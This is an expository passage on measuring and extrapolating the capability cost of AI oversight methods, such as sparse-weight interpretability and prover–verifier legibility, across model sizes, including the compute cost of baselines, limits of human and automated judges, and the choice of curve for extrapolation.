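When Gao and colleagues made their model wider but kept the number of non-zero weights fixed, both capability and interpretability improved. When they instead kept the total number of weights fixed and set more of them to zero, the circuits became smaller but the model became less capable. Their training procedure calculates an update for every weight, including the zeros, so the wider models also used more compute. Because the improvement was not measured at equal compute, it doesn't show whether the 100-fold to 1,000-fold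 penalty shrinks with size.

Gao and colleagues write that models of this kind are unlikely ever to approach the efficiency of ordinary ones. They also report that they could not yet keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a later survey, lists the same size limit and the extra compute as open problems. The benefit may also shrink with scale, since a circuit for a complicated skill could be too large for anyone to understand.

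Developers might be able to keep the ordinary model and use a sparse one only to study the ordinary one. Gao and colleagues trained small sparse models alongside ordinary ones, with connecting layers that translate between the two. Changing one feature in the sparse model, such as the type of quotation mark, changed the ordinary model's output in the expected direction. The ordinary model loses no capability this way, but the developer must still spend compute on training the sparse one. The researchers call these results preliminary.

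### What changes at the frontier

A parallel baseline run takes much more compute for a frontier model than for a small one. How much it adds depends on which stage of training the oversight method changes. Suppose pretraining takes 100 units of compute and later training takes 20 (invented figures). If the method affects only later training, the baseline can branch off after pretraining and adds 20 units, or about 17%. Running later training three times with the method and three times without it, to average out some of the chance variation, would add 100 units, or 83%. If the method changes pretraining, as data filtering and weight sparsity do, even one baseline requires training a second frontier model.

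Developers therefore have reasons to use cheaper comparisons, such as the previous model or small-scale trials. The previous model usually differs in data, size and tuning as well as in the oversight method, so comparing against it has the same faults as a before-and-after measurement. Small-scale trials isolate the method's effect better, but Bai and colleagues' results suggest that even the sign of that effect can change with model size.

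Developers also keep many results private. If a developer drops a method because it reduces capability too much and publishes nothing about it, the public record will overrepresent methods that reduce capability less. Published work can also omit details needed to estimate a trend. OpenAI did not disclose the size of the prover in its original prover–verifier experiment, so comparing it with the 7-billion-parameter rerun couldn't show how the legibility tax changes with size, even if the two experiments were otherwise the same.

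Usually only the developer can measure a method's capability cost, because outsiders can test the released model but not the model the developer would have had without the method. Developers also have an interest in the result, since a company that has promised to use a method may want its cost to look small, and one that wants to drop it may prefer a large figure. That doesn't make their results wrong, and Gao and colleagues reported a very unflattering figure for their own method. But an outside evaluator could check such a figure properly only with access to both models and a record of how the developer tuned them.

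The oversight benefit can also change with model size. In its work on the monitorability tax, OpenAI found that larger models were generally harder to monitor than smaller ones of equal capability. A method that lowers capability by 3 points in both a small model and a large one may therefore provide much less oversight in the large one. In the prover–verifier game, developers can enlarge the verifier along with the prover, but the people who read the solutions stay the same.

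Human judges can also fail to see differences between models. When paid workers compared Askell and colleagues' prompted models, the ratings rose steadily with model size from 197 million to 13 billion parameters, then hardly changed at 52 billion. The researchers doubted that the two largest models were equally capable, and attributed the similar ratings to the workers' limited training and their incentive to finish quickly. Researchers who used similar judges to measure legibility could mistake the judges' limits for a real plateau in the benefit.

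Automated checkers can fail in a similar way. Canale notes that a fixed checker may find a shrinking share of a stronger model's failures, which makes oversight look easier than it is. Canale recommends running the test both with a fixed checker and with one that grows with the model. The difference between the results shows how much of the trend comes from the checker.

### What a credible extrapolation needs

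Researchers who can't run the comparison on a frontier model can run it on a series of smaller ones and extrapolate the trend. Canale's protocol specifies at least five sizes spanning a hundredfold range, all from one family and trained on the same data with the same recipe. If the recipe changes, its effect gets mixed up with the effect of size. In public data that Canale reanalysed, the smallest models went through 60 rounds of training against adversarial inputs and the largest only 5. This probably inflated the capability cost for the smallest models and made the cost seem to grow more slowly with size than it does.

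A single recipe should allow different hyperparameters at each model size, because a learning rate that suits a 1-billion-parameter model may be poor for one with 70 billion. It is fairer to use the same data, training stages and amount of tuning at every size, for both the baseline and the constrained run. Researchers should also consider which model produced the training data, since feedback from a large model may suit the larger models in the series better.

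At each size, researchers should adjust the method until it reaches the same level of oversight, for example until people judge 85% of solutions correctly, before measuring capability. They should choose problems that are equally hard for each baseline, because a test that suits the smallest model may be too easy for the largest. Canale suggests using the model family's own curve of capability against size to convert the change in capability into compute, which makes results at different sizes easier to compare.

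Researchers also have to state the functional form, the kind of curve they use to extend the results. Suppose a method costs 12, 8, 6 and 5 points at 1, 4, 16 and 64 billion parameters (invented figures). Three reasonable curves all pass within a point of every measurement, but they disagree about a model with about a trillion parameters:

| Assumed curve | Predicted cost at 1,024 billion parameters |
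|---|---|
| A fixed floor plus a part that shrinks with size | 4.3 points |
| A power law that shrinks towards zero | 2.6 points |
| The same fall in points each time the size quadruples | −0.3 points |

Training runs vary enough that four measurements are too few to determine which curve is right. Researchers should choose the form before they see the results, or report the predictions of every plausible form. A power law with a positive coefficient can never go below zero, so it is a poor choice if the capability cost might become a gain. Canale therefore recommends a model that allows negative values.

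Bai and colleagues describe another possible form. During much of training, the reward rose roughly in a straight line with the square root of a measure of how far the model had drifted from its starting point, and the lines for models of different sizes looked parallel. If that holds, one could train a small model and use the slope of its line to predict the reward of a larger one. But Bai and colleagues did not show that benchmark scores follow the same pattern.

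Even a good series of measurements leaves predictions for frontier models quite uncertain. Canale calculates that estimating an exponent to within 0.1 requires burden measurements accurate to roughly 11–19% at each size, depending on the number and range of sizes. If researchers achieve this with models from 1 to 100 billion parameters and extrapolate to 10 trillion, the target is 1,000 times larger than the middle of their range on a log scale (10 billion). An error of 0.1 in the exponent therefore changes the prediction by a factor of 1,000^0.1, or about 2.

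A simple check on an extrapolation is to leave out the largest model, predict its result from the smaller ones, and compare the prediction with the measured result. In Bai and colleagues' series, extrapolating from only the small models would have predicted a loss at 13 billion parameters, but the measured result was a gain.

The check needs repeated runs. In Canale's experiment on agreement with users, the first run at 72 billion parameters needed far more training than expected from the smaller models, suggesting that the amount required had begun to rise steeply. Canale then added two more runs at that size, and both fell within the predicted range. With all three included, the exponent dropped from 0.89 to 0.83 and the sign of a late rise disappeared. A developer with only one frontier run could not have told whether the rise was real or due to variation between runs.
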